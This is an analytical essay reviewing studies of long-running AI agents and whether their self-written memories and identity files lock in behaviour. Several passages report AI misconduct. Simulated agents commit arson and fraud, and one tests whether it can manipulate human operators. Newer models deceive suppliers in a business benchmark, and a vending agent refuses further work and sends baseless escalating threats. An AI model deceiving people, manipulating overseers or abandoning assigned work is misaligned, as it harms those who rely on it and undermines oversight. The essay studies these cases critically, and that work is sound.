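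The restored agent's description included an instruction to be careful, but the user had asked it five times to be quick. An agent that had never seen the edited description might well have given the same brisk answers. An experimenter could test this by sending the same five messages to an agent whose description was never edited. If that agent also scored 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect. If it scored 3.0, the user's requests would account for a leftover of 0.2, and the other 0.48 would have to come from something the restored agent wrote or saved while the edited description was in use.

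The experiment had no condition that restored the description and also cleared the memories. Such a condition would give the model exactly the same input as the control, so it could only reproduce the control's score. That would confirm that the memories carried the effect but would not show which part of them did.

The equal scores in the second and third rows can't show that memory has no effect of its own, because the edit alone had already reached 7, the top of the scale. The scoring model also saw which self-description was active, so it was not blind to that part of the experiment. If each of the five tasks produced one answer, a one-point change in a single answer would move an average by 0.2 and h by 0.04. The experimenter calls the result preliminary.

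### Obeying a stored request

Tests of ordinary personal assistants give more support to the obedience explanation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models in two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a questionable claim in a five-turn chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation and opened a new chat with three neutral questions, so the claim could reach the second chat only through notes the agent had chosen to save.

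In one task, the user insisted that throwing away belongings was never right and promoted a method of keeping everything. The agent saved this as the user's preference. In the new chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent told the client to catalogue every item by that method.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of cases when the agent had saved it and 35.6 per cent when it had not. This gap can't be attributed to the note alone, because the agents chose what to save and may have saved claims they already found convincing. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, so the agents were not only obeying the user.

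Editing the note is a better test of cause and effect. With one model, MiniMax-M3, it reduced failures on questions in the claim's own field from 36.3 to 30.3 per cent in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9 to 31.6 per cent in OpenClaw. These reductions look small, but MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in only about 23 per cent of runs, so most runs had no such note to edit. If the failure rates cover all runs, as their closeness to the model's overall rates suggests, then a fall of 6 points overall amounts to roughly

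6 / 0.23 = 26 points

among the runs with a saved claim. That would be most of the 32.5-point gap between saved and unsaved claims across all models. On this rough estimate, changing the note removed most of its influence, and there was little hysteresis left to explain.

Newer models also relied on the claims much less often. GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8 per cent of cases in Hermes-Agent and 53.5 per cent in OpenClaw, while GPT-6-Sol failed in 15.2 and 12.7 per cent. But even in the newer models, a saved note more than doubled the failure rate.

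### A second attempt at measuring the leftover

The experimenter behind the GPT-4.1-mini test ran a follow-up in April 2026 that removed the user's requests for speed. It used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three runs of each. The memories were now 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Instead of a scoring model, the follow-up used two automatic measures of how much each answer differed from the matching control answer. The table shows the more reliable measure, distance in meaning, and the average answer length in characters.

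| Condition | GPT-4o-mini: distance | GPT-4o-mini: length | Claude Haiku 4.5: distance | Claude Haiku 4.5: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0 | 1,580 | 0 | 1,726 |
| Edited description | 0.153 | 508 | 0.130 | 1,530 |
| Edited, with 50 items | 0.196 | 318 | 0.184 | 818 |
| Restored, with 50 items | 0.149 | 575 | 0.145 | 1,143 |

The average leftover on this measure was 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5, well above the 0.30 threshold the experimenter had set in advance. Adding 50 short items to the restored agent's context moved its answers away from the control, and the figures cannot be a trace of the edit. People had written the items beforehand, and the agent no longer saw the edited description, so nothing in its input came from the edited period.

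Claude's answer lengths fit this explanation. The edited description shortened its answers by about 200 characters, while the original description with the 50 items shortened them by nearly 600, probably because Claude copied the brevity of the items. Two answers can also be equally far from the control but differ from it in different ways. Some of the distance may be ordinary variation between runs, because the follow-up compared each control answer only with itself.

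The experimenter acknowledged that the follow-up could not separate persistence from a general sensitivity to context, and planned a larger study of 2,700 answers that would add one condition with cleared memories and another with irrelevant filler of the same length as the memories. Nobody appears to have published its results. The filler would show how much of the effect comes from length alone, but testing whether an edit persists also requires memories that the agent forms under the edited description.

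Both experiments illustrate a framework that divides an agent into five changeable layers: its initial training, its later training in how to behave, its self-description, its memory, and any further changes to its parameters during use. The framework predicts that an agent will be hardest to govern when a layer changes quickly, strongly affects the others, and is hard to reverse or observe. The danger it describes is a long series of small edits, each reasonable by itself, that add up to behaviour nobody approved.

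The experiments tested only two of these layers, the self-description and the memory. Both are plain text that a person can read, so the experiments provide no evidence about hidden changes deeper in the system. They do suggest that restoring an identity file does not fully correct the agent if the user's old requests remain in another file.

### Corrections that miss the copies

Corrections can also fail when they change a fact but not what the agent concluded from it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. When a fact in memory was corrected but an outdated conclusion drawn from it remained, the system answered 90.7 per cent correctly. Removing the conclusion as well raised accuracy to 99.6 per cent. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length gave 99.1 per cent, so the drop in accuracy came from the conclusion's content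 rather than from the extra text.

In the shop, the equivalent would be correcting the note that blamed a port strike for order 14 but keeping the rule that A's delays come from outside events. The longer the owner waits to correct the note, the more such rules will accumulate. The researchers varied the delay before the correction and found that correcting only the source fell further behind as more conclusions were based on the error.

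Time alone doesn't clear out the copies either. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, experimenters let an agent write several versions of an old claim to memory, then added a verified correction. Over 30 further searches, with nothing new written to memory, the old versions stayed almost as prominent in the results and could crowd out the stored correction.

A deleted entry can come back if its sources remain. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), researchers deleted a travel itinerary from a personal agent's memory and confirmed it was gone. After the agent sat idle for 11 minutes, an entry reappeared, and the surviving records could have supplied it. The software had a more thorough way to forget a subject, which also cleared summaries and cancelled pending work, but the researchers did not use it in this test.

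The feedback loop in *More Memory, Worse Agents* can also bring back a deleted rule, because records of what the agent did under the rule stay in memory and the agent may derive the same rule from them again. The evidence is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with such a cycle but doesn't prove it. Ding and colleagues found an easy way to return to an earlier state in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and none of the works they coded reported how well recovery worked.

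Erasing a mistake from the record can do harm when the mistake has already affected the world. If the agent meant to order 50 boxes and ordered 500, an owner who changes the diary to read "50" hides the reason to cancel the other 450. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested two models in a similar situation. They recovered from the error in 50.1 per cent of cases when the researchers left the record alone, but in only 43.7 per cent when the researchers rewrote it as if the agent had used the correct value all along. Recovery rose to 65.8 per cent when the researchers kept the error in the record and added a truthful note. A neutral note made almost no difference. The truthful note contained the verified correct value, which the owner of a working agent may not have.

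### Agents that rewrite their own profiles

In the experiments with self-descriptions, a person edited the descriptions. An agent that can edit its own profile might push itself towards an extreme. For example, a ruthless character could read that it is ruthless, act ruthlessly, write about what it did, and then drop one of its few remaining scruples. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which this process would be visible.

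The researchers placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with too little water for everyone. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. On every turn, each character saw its fixed original profile and a current profile that began as a copy of it. The profiles listed values, personality, goals and "moral boundaries" (things the character would not do). As in the simulated town of 2023, characters reflected once the importance scores of their new memories passed a certain total. The model then reread the important memories and decided whether to revise the current profile.

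The researchers tried three thresholds, with one run of 40 turns for each:

| Total importance needed for a reflection | Characters that changed their profile | Average turn of first change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

More chances to reflect led to more and earlier edits, as expected from how the threshold works. Even so, only 8 of the 75 characters changed anything, and each did so once. The instructions included a statement that most reflections change nothing, which encouraged the model to make few edits.

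In a separate pilot of nine runs, with a threshold of 60 and up to 300 turns, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception. One exiled negotiator wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." A cult leader in the ruthless group resolved not to use spiritual language to disguise a desire for power.

In the three pilot runs for which Ng and colleagues give a breakdown, no group had a net loss of boundaries, and the ruthless group gained nine in the run with the most water. If self-revision naturally ran to extremes, the ruthless characters should have ended with fewer boundaries than they started with, so these edits count against that idea. But after the researchers merged near-duplicates and sorted the rest, the ruthless group had gained only one boundary that protected anyone else.

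The evidence has other limits. The model saw the fixed original profile on every turn, which may have kept the character from changing or led the model to tell a story of moral growth. Claude's training may also lead it to make honest and considerate statements whatever character it plays. Nearly all the characters died in these three runs, after which they could not revise themselves. Counting boundaries also gives a trivial addition the same weight as the reversal of a central principle.

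The edits also don't show that anyone behaved differently. The simulation did not enforce the boundaries, and the researchers did not test whether new ones predicted later actions. Hale, a water trader, revised his profile five times in one run and came to describe himself as "capable of self-deception", but he never completed a trade. His edits record how Claude Haiku 4.5 narrated his situation, and he could have written them all without changing what he did.

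The same simulation could provide the missing test of hysteresis. An experimenter could restore a character's original profile after the character has revised it, but leave its notebooks unchanged. The character would have written these notebooks itself, with no user asking for a particular style. Comparing it with a copy whose notebooks were also restored would show how much of the change the notebooks had preserved.

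How often agents edit themselves also depends on the model and the starting text. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the SOUL file that holds their persona. Agents based on weaker models read the posts without changing their files, while those based on MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote theirs especially often. Agents made such changes much less often when the starting file had strong safety rules. The low rate in the desert simulation is therefore not a reliable estimate for other agents.

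### When a stored persona stops holding

A written identity can also influence an agent too little. In February 2026, a personal assistant called Paul, based on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also denied that it could send messages on Discord, even though the user was reading its reply there. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the cause in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

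He first suspected that the agent had gradually lost its persona after many "heartbeats" in a row, the automatic messages that regularly prompt it to check whether anything needs doing. But repeating the heartbeats, and even replaying the original conversation word for word, produced no failures in 46 attempts as long as the model received its persona on every turn.

The fault was in the harness, which included the persona in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) when a session began but not when it resumed. In one reconstructed session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second. The conversation history remained, including everything the agent had said as Paul.

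Fraile Navarro then deliberately varied when the agent was given the persona. The agent showed none of the symptoms in 20 sessions when it was given the persona on every turn, but at least one in 37 of 40 sessions when it was given the persona only at the start. A single heartbeat caused symptoms in all ten sessions that had only one, and further heartbeats did not make failure more likely. When a conversation with many references to Paul replaced the heartbeat, the agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions, even though its system prompt no longer mentioned Paul.

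The agent's history as Paul could therefore sustain the persona for a while, but one routine heartbeat message was usually enough to break it. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the lock-in hypothesis, in which an agent's own past words hold it to an identity. It also fits the other findings on persistence, since the agent followed whichever parts of its context were prominent at the time. A heartbeat differs from a human conversation in both source and content, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

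When the persona was restored to the system prompt, the agent resumed speaking as Paul in all ten sessions that tested this. In five other sessions, it went from speaking about Paul to speaking as Paul within one conversation. The period without the persona had no visible lasting effect, so h was close to zero on this measure.

Arguing with the agent worked less well. When the user contradicted it, as in the original incident, it resumed normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. Some of these recoveries were superficial. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered who was speaking, and only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona in their system prompt. He had revised his classification of these answers after coders disagreed, but his original scheme gave a similar contrast, with 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 answering as Paul.

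The agent could also lose the persona without any outward sign. When the user's message did not mention Paul by name, none of ten agents said anything odd, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked. These tests covered one model and one harness, and they measured who the agent said it was, not what it decided. An agent that calls itself Claude could still read Paul's note praising supplier A and place another order.

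Repetition seems to maintain a persona. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), eight characters each held 100-turn conversations. They scored 4.48 for fidelity to their roles when the software periodically refreshed the persona description, and 3.61 when they had a fixed prompt and the full history. A harness that reloads an identity file on every turn, as OpenClaw does by default, should therefore give that file a strong influence on the agent's behaviour, whether its contents are good or bad.

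In *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, Menon (2026) proposes keeping an agent's identity and its memories in separate files, so that if one is lost the other can help rebuild it. He reports no experiment on whether this works. If it does, it will also make errors harder to remove, since a bad self-description could be restored from the memories after the agent's owner had corrected it.

*Selective Rigidity* treats binding too strongly and binding too weakly as one problem. An agent should resist pressure to abandon its identity but still accept legitimate corrections. The paper proves that a filter that uses only the agent's current output can score at most about one quarter on a measure that combines these two abilities. Such a limit could arise if the filter can't distinguish pressure from correction and accepts each with probability p. It then accepts a correction with probability p and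 resists pressure with probability 1 − p, and the product, p(1 − p), is at most 1/4.

The shop's agent could face this problem if someone added "Stop relying on supplier A" to its file. The sentence might come from the owner, who has counted the late deliveries, or from a sales representative for supplier B. The edit would be identical either way, so the agent would need a record of where it came from to know whether to accept it.

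## Did memory drive a simulated agent to vote for its own deletion?

The published evidence doesn't show that memory drove the vote. In a simulated town in 2026, an agent called Mira and its partner Flora set fire to public buildings, and Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own deletion. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The diary may have recorded the decision without influencing it, even though the entry sounds like an agent sacrificing itself to stay consistent with its past. The town's designers had also given Mira plenty of other reasons to behave dramatically.

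### Five towns with the same rules

The case comes from Emergence World, a simulation by the New York company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town of more than 40 locations whose clock and weather follow New York's. Each agent has a role and more than 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, publishing blog posts, punching a neighbour and burning down a building.

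The company ran five copies of the town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. The agents had the same roles and starting resources in every copy, and only the models differed. Within each of the first four copies, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth had three agents on Gemini 3 Flash, three on Grok 4.1 Fast, two on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two on GPT-5-mini. Mira and Flora were two of the Gemini agents.

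Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can steal more or earn them by describing recent achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant.

Agents govern the town by proposing measures and voting on them, and an administrator program carries out those that pass. The original design allowed votes to change the constitution, create an agent or delete one.

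In the table of outcomes, the crime counts come from Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

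The Grok agents were all dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and died within a week.

Press reports such as Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, repeat the blog's crime counts. The blog counts 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations, and neither source explains the difference. The paper also reports that a language model flagged 600 actions in that world as violations, but this count includes lies, failed attempts and occasions when an agent only wrote about a crime. The paper also gives two figures for the number of fires Flora set, 28 in one place and 56 in another. The list with the figure of 28 has 55 fires across all agents, so 56 may be roughly the total for the whole town.

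### What is known about the vote

The blog briefly reports that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after "a breakdown in governance and relationship stability" and explained the vote in the diary. Emergence AI calls this a milestone for multi-agent research, but the paper never mentions it, even though one of the paper's worked examples covers Flora's fires in the mixed world.

*AI社会实验* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives a fuller story but doesn't say where the details come from. On the fourth day, a change in economic policy left three agents without energy, and they died. Mira described the deaths as a successful purge. The next day Flora burned the town hall and the library, and Mira burned the police station. The two then dominated the town through arson, theft and violence until the remaining agents drafted an "agent removal act" against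 them. By the time Mira voted for its own removal, its relationship with Flora was breaking down too. Its last message to Flora was "See you in the permanent archive", in the English version quoted by the security company Malwarebytes.

These accounts disagree about which world this happened in. 虎嗅网 places it in the mixed world, while Malwarebytes and the news site ForkLog describe it alongside the 683 crimes of the Gemini world. Mira can't have died in the reported run of the Gemini world, because all ten agents survived it. The mixed world fits better because it lost seven agents. However, the company ran each world several times and published figures from one representative run, so the vote could also come from a run with no published figures.

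It is also unclear whether the removal act was a new law or just the motion to delete Mira and Flora. The act doesn't appear in the other accounts, and the town didn't need a new law because its rules already allowed agents to remove each other by vote.

Under those rules, the vote looks less solitary than the headlines suggest. A proposal needed the support of at least 70 per cent of all agents, which is seven votes with ten agents alive, or five with seven alive, as there would have been after the three deaths that 虎嗅网 reports. For Mira's vote to be the deciding one, six other agents in the first case, or four in the second, must already have voted to delete it. Either way, that is most of the other agents. Mira could still have blocked the deletion, at least for the moment, by withholding its vote.

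### What Mira could read before it voted

The case supports the lock-in hypothesis only if text from Mira's memory changed the decision. The harness assembled a new prompt for each agent at the start of every turn. According to the template in Akkil and colleagues' paper, the prompt contained several kinds of stored text:

- labels for the agent's relationships, each with a level of trust and a reason
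- stored memories, with dates
- summaries of past experiences and conversations
- "soul" entries, meaning core beliefs that the agent could add or delete itself.

The soul entries are the closest thing in the town to an identity file. The template describes them, in square brackets, as "core identity truths that override all other context". It also uses square brackets for notes about what a block contains, so the agents may not have seen those exact words. They did see an instruction to add soul entries very rarely, and only for their deepest realisations about who they were.

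If self-written memory locked Mira into its vote, a soul entry is a likely cause. Suppose Mira wrote a soul entry on the fifth day saying that a town without coherent rules should not continue. The harness would have shown the model that sentence on every later turn, including the vote. Whether Mira wrote anything like this is unknown.

The diary was less certain to reach the model, because the template has no block for it. An agent wrote entries with one tool and had to call another to read them. Diary text might also have reached the prompt indirectly, if a summary included it or the agent copied a sentence into its memories. But nothing published shows that Mira reread the diary before voting, and the blog doesn't give the order of events. If Mira had already decided how to vote when it wrote the famous line, the line can't have caused the decision.

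The line is also hard to interpret without the rest of the entry. "Coherence" might mean acting consistently with Mira's view of itself, the motive in Aronson's self-consistency version of dissonance theory. It might equally mean the order of a town that Mira had helped to wreck, or a satisfying end to one of its social experiments. ForkLog's version has "autonomy preserving integrity" instead, which makes the motive sound more like a moral principle.

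Mira may not have written everything in its memory. The tools let two agents in the same place share memories through a "neural link", and 虎嗅网 reports that Mira and Flora did so. So an idea that started in Flora's notes could have reached Mira as a memory. That would still be lock-in through stored text, but the agent would not be reading about its own past.

The tool-call logs could resolve much of this, because they should record whether Mira opened the diary, which soul entries it had added and when it voted. Akkil and colleagues say they are releasing the logs, but in June 2026 the project's GitHub page, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, still listed the tool-call data as "coming soon". The page linked to replays of the five worlds, but nobody appears to have published a reconstruction of what Mira read before the vote.

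### Why Mira might have set fires anyway

Mira's role gave it a reason to disrupt the town. The prompt made it a behaviour analyst who should run experiments on other agents, test their trust and spread "strategic information". Its ultimate aim was to predict behaviour well enough to "engineer specific outcomes". An agent with these instructions might treat a fire and three deaths as part of an experiment. Flora's job was to control the flow of resources, and its instructions suggested using them to win loyalty or "destabilize rivals".

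The general instructions pushed every agent towards action. Under the heading "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", they warned that empty talk would drain energy and influence faster. Agents had to maintain an influence score, and the listed ways to do this included punching and intimidating others, although the same passage called physical violence criminal. Under the town's constitution, only changes in the state of the world counted as action, and a fire is such a change.

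The arson tool's description called arson an extreme criminal act, to be used only if "your character" is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This works partly as a stage direction, since a model that has already started to play an embittered rebel can read the description as meaning that the tool is for that role. Akkil and colleagues say that the tools for crimes exist to create moral dilemmas, so the temptation was deliberate.

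Memory could plausibly have made things worse here. After the first fire, Mira's record would include burning down a police station. The model could combine that with the tool's description of who burns buildings, conclude that Mira is driven to destruction, and burn another building. Each new fire would strengthen that conclusion, as Bem's self-perception theory would suggest. This is the best case for a memory-driven spiral in Emergence World, but it is a conjecture, since a model inclined to play a destructive character would behave the same way.

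Survival pressure explains theft much better than arson. A theft could bring in up to ten credits, while burning a building brought in none and closed it to everyone for four hours. The agents needed the library to maintain their knowledge score and the town hall to pass proposals, so Flora's fires on the fifth day interfered with its own needs as well as everyone else's. In that respect, the fires are a clearer example than the vote of an agent acting against its interests, although a four-hour closure is a minor loss.

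Flora's influence is harder to dismiss. In the paper's breakdown of the mixed world, Flora committed 114 violations and Mira 102, together 91 per cent of the total. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three, although its role was to "manufacture productive conflict" and the suggested methods included physical confrontations. Anchor also took fewer actions, but its violation rate was still only 0.6 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mira and 7.8 per cent for Flora. All three had the same model and the same kind of memory, so Mira and Flora's influence on each other may explain the difference.

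Flora's campaign did escalate, from three buildings on the fourth day to twelve on the twelfth by the paper's count. But the paper gives no similar counts for Mira, and it doesn't show whether either agent was reading its own justifications in between. Two agents can also escalate by reacting to each other's latest provocation.

Kade, an agent running on Claude in the same mixed world, is a clearer example of a remembered past affecting a decision. Flora burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora with a list of those fires and later stole from it twice. The list shows that Kade's context contained a record of what Flora had done. The threat and thefts were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed world, and Kade committed none in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. The violations look more like retaliation than a habit, and the record was accurate,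 so this isn't lock-in.

### Why an agent might vote to delete itself

None of these explanations of the fires directly explains the vote. Under its instructions, each agent's ultimate goal was to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", and survival pressure should make an agent resist deletion. If Mira had been defending its earlier choices, one would expect it to stay in power and set another fire.

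The vote could even be the opposite of lock-in. Most of the town had concluded that Mira should go, and Mira agreed. The instructions also asked agents to do what was best for the community and to vote with a critical mind. A model that gives no special weight to the agent it is playing might well decide that a town is better off without a serial arsonist. On this reading, Mira did change course in response to evidence, though doing so meant voting for deletion.

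In *The World that deleted itself*, the Substack newsletter writer reamby gives a more sympathetic account, in which Mira judged that the town was no longer worth living in and took the only exit available. Mira may have made that judgment, but voting for deletion was not the only option. Mira could have left the motion one vote short, and an agent that simply wanted to die could have stopped recharging. reamby's argument that the designers' assumptions about society shaped the results is more persuasive, because an agent can vote for its own deletion only if someone has made deletion subject to a vote.

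Dramatic role-play could explain the whole sequence, from the romance and the fires to the quarrel and the farewell. The prompt encouraged agents to show strong feelings through hugs, kisses and flirting, and included an instruction to end each turn with a phrase describing their mood. Mira and Flora had labelled each other romantic partners. According to Malwarebytes, *The Guardian* called the pair an AI Bonnie and Clyde. Outlaw couples are common in fiction and their stories rarely end happily, so a model trained on such stories could have produced a similar plot. The mention of a permanent archive may have been practical as well as poetic, because the town had a public archive that agents could search.

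Mira might also have staged its own removal to see what would happen, since its job was to influence behaviour and it believed people were watching. The blog reports that Mira treated the human operators as experimental subjects and tested whether its posts on the town's billboard could manipulate them. The blog doesn't connect these tests to the vote, so this is speculation, but the idea that the diary trapped Mira needs at least as much evidence.

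### The same memory in other worlds

The Claude world had the same memory system and the same roles, including a Mira and a Flora, and recorded no violence, theft or arson. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent of those votes were in favour. Neither this kind of memory system nor Mira's role therefore produces violence by itself.

The crime count understates the wrongdoing in that world. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said about their finances against the town's records and confirmed 18 cases of fraud, more than in any other world. Typically, an agent with unspent credits told its neighbours that it had none and would shut down without help. Memory could also conceivably have locked the Claude agents into a peaceful habit. They passed about a dozen measures on the first day and every proposal on the second, and kept legislating at a similar pace to the end.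 A model that tends to agree would do the same without any notes, so the pattern can't show whether memory was the cause.

The Gemini world is a closer comparison for Mira, because the same model played Mira there with the same instructions and alongside the same Flora. All ten agents were still alive at the end, so the model, role, partner and memory system together were evidently not enough to make Mira delete itself. The mixed world had different neighbours, different events and a good deal of chance. Memory might still have mattered by preserving something that happened only in the mixed world.

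Agents in the Grok world became violent without a long memory. They began with empty memory stores, like all the other agents, and were punching each other within hours. By the end of the first day, five of them had committed violations.

The model itself was a much better predictor of behaviour. Gemini agents broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of their actions in their own world and 4.2 per cent in the mixed one. Kade, the risk researcher, broke them in 0.07 per cent of actions when run on Claude in the mixed world and 3.6 per cent when run on Grok in the Grok world. Behaviour also seemed to depend on the other agents. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions among themselves and 0.4 per cent in the mixed world. Their prompts had the same form in both places, so the difference probably came from what the other agents did or from what the Grok agents remembered of it. The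 study can't separate these explanations, because agents living in a peaceful town also form memories of a peaceful town.

### The missing comparison

The study didn't include a world without memory or one with edited memories. Without such a comparison, even complete logs could show only that Mira read a certain entry before voting, not that the entry changed the vote. Akkil and colleagues say that their observations illustrate what the platform can reveal and are not causal claims about the models. The blog has a similar disclaimer, although it also describes Mira's act as voluntary.

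Rerunning the whole town with and without memory would be a slow way to test whether memory drove the vote, because such votes may be rare. The company says the broad outcome of each world was consistent across its runs, but it doesn't say whether any other agent voted for its own removal. Suppose this happens in one run in ten when agents have memory, and never when they don't. Thirty runs of each kind would then produce about three such votes, all in the runs with memory. If memory made no difference, three votes would still all fall in those runs about one time in eight, so 60 simulated towns might not settle the question.

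Replaying only the vote would take much less computation. If the company kept the full prompt from that turn, it could give it to the same model a few hundred times and count the votes for removal. It could repeat the test without the soul entries, without Mira's own interpretations of events, or with those interpretations attributed to another agent. Every version should keep the plain record of the fires and deaths, since an agent that doesn't know what it has done faces a different decision. If Mira voted for removal 80 per cent of the time with the soul entries and 20 per cent without them, that would be strong evidence that they drove the vote. If it voted for removal just as often without them, something else in the prompt or the model would have to explain the vote.

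A replay would miss any earlier influence of memory, such as encouraging the fires that turned the town against Mira. To test for that, Emergence AI could restart the simulation from the fifth day, just after the first fires, with several versions of Mira's notes. The company has announced a second season with newer models in the same five kinds of world, but it lists no world without memory.

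## What do other long-running agents show?

Records of other agents that ran for days or weeks include examples of bias, raised stakes and failed correction, the three steps in the claim. But no published run shows an agent's own notes causing the whole sequence. In one of the most dramatic breakdowns, the model wrote a diary entry every day but never looked one up.

A record is useful here if it shows what the agent wrote, whether that text came back into its context, and what the agent did next. Hardly any of these records also show what the agent would have done without the text.

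### A late delivery becomes a crime

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock by email, set prices and have the machine filled. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To use anything older, it had to save the information in one of three memory stores and look it up later. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

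Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But every model had runs that broke down, usually because of the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived that morning. They sometimes arrived later in the day, so its attempt to fill the machine failed, though checking again later would have solved the problem.

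In Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated this as a system failure. It also wrongly believed that the rules would end the business after ten days without sales. It sent urgent emails to an imaginary executive team and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. It then refused to do any more work, although by its own count it still had $476.

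A supplier had sent the goods that Claude 3.5 Haiku ordered, but the model checked its inventory once, before they arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day with growing threats and shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second. It eventually demanded $30,926.50, more than a hundred times the $272.50 refund it claimed for the goods.

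Haiku's run is a good example of failed correction but a weaker one of raised stakes. Haiku never made the check that would have proved it wrong, like the agent in Du's example that never retries a working service. Its threats grew, but an angrier email took no more effort to send than a polite one, and the daily fee was the same either way. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that sends supplier A increasingly rude letters without changing the size of its orders. Another Sonnet run came closer to raising the stakes. The model blamed its location for poor sales caused by its own failure to stock the machine, and it began looking into permits and new sites.

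Haiku used its memory heavily and may have reread its grievances there, but it didn't need to. Its recent emails were still in its context, so each new threat could continue from the last. Stored notes are an even less likely cause in Sonnet's case, because it wrote a long summary every day, including whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved any of them. The summaries may still have affected it briefly, while they remained in its recent history, but older ones could not have. An agent can evidently become stuck in a false story without rereading its old notes.

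Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down when their context filled up and the oldest messages began to drop out. The table gives averages for five of the nine models they compared.

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until the context was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
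| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two was only 0.17. Nine averages are too few to rule out a modest link, but Sonnet typically kept selling for seven weeks after it began losing its earliest messages.

In another test, versions of GPT-4o mini that saw more of their history did worse than those that saw less. Their mistakes may have stayed in view for longer, or the model may have handled long contexts badly. All the versions could keep notes, so the test doesn't show whether notes helped or harmed them.

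Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, and for more than 800 messages it did little except lament its situation. Then it reread a delivery email, noticed the date and realised that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It had the machine filled and made some sales. The unaltered email helped because it gave the delivery date, which a summary saying "the supplier failed to deliver" would have left out.

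### The same business with newer models

These breakdowns are a poor guide to current models. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* in September 2026, again starting with $500 and ending the year with an average of $15,515. The company estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

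GPT-6 Astra seems to have got through a year of unreliable deliveries in all five of its runs without a collapse like Sonnet's. The leaderboard lists a margin of only $1,074 either side of the model's average, and that margin would have been more than twice as large if even one run had ended with nothing.

The newer runs raise a different concern because all three models deceived suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments "as a written policy".

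A written policy could turn one dishonest choice into a routine, because an agent can follow it without reconsidering the choice. That makes it a better candidate for lock-in than the meltdowns of 2025. The evidence for lock-in would be strong if Grok 4.7 read the policy before hiding later shipments and hid fewer of them when an experimenter removed it. But the task rewards only money, so Grok might have kept hiding shipments even without the policy.

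### Looking for tea in the wrong game

Gemini's attempts at the video game Pokémon Blue match the hypothesis more closely, because the harness fed the model's own goals and summaries back to it as it played. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes how false claims got into both, a problem it calls context poisoning. The model could then spend a very long time pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals.

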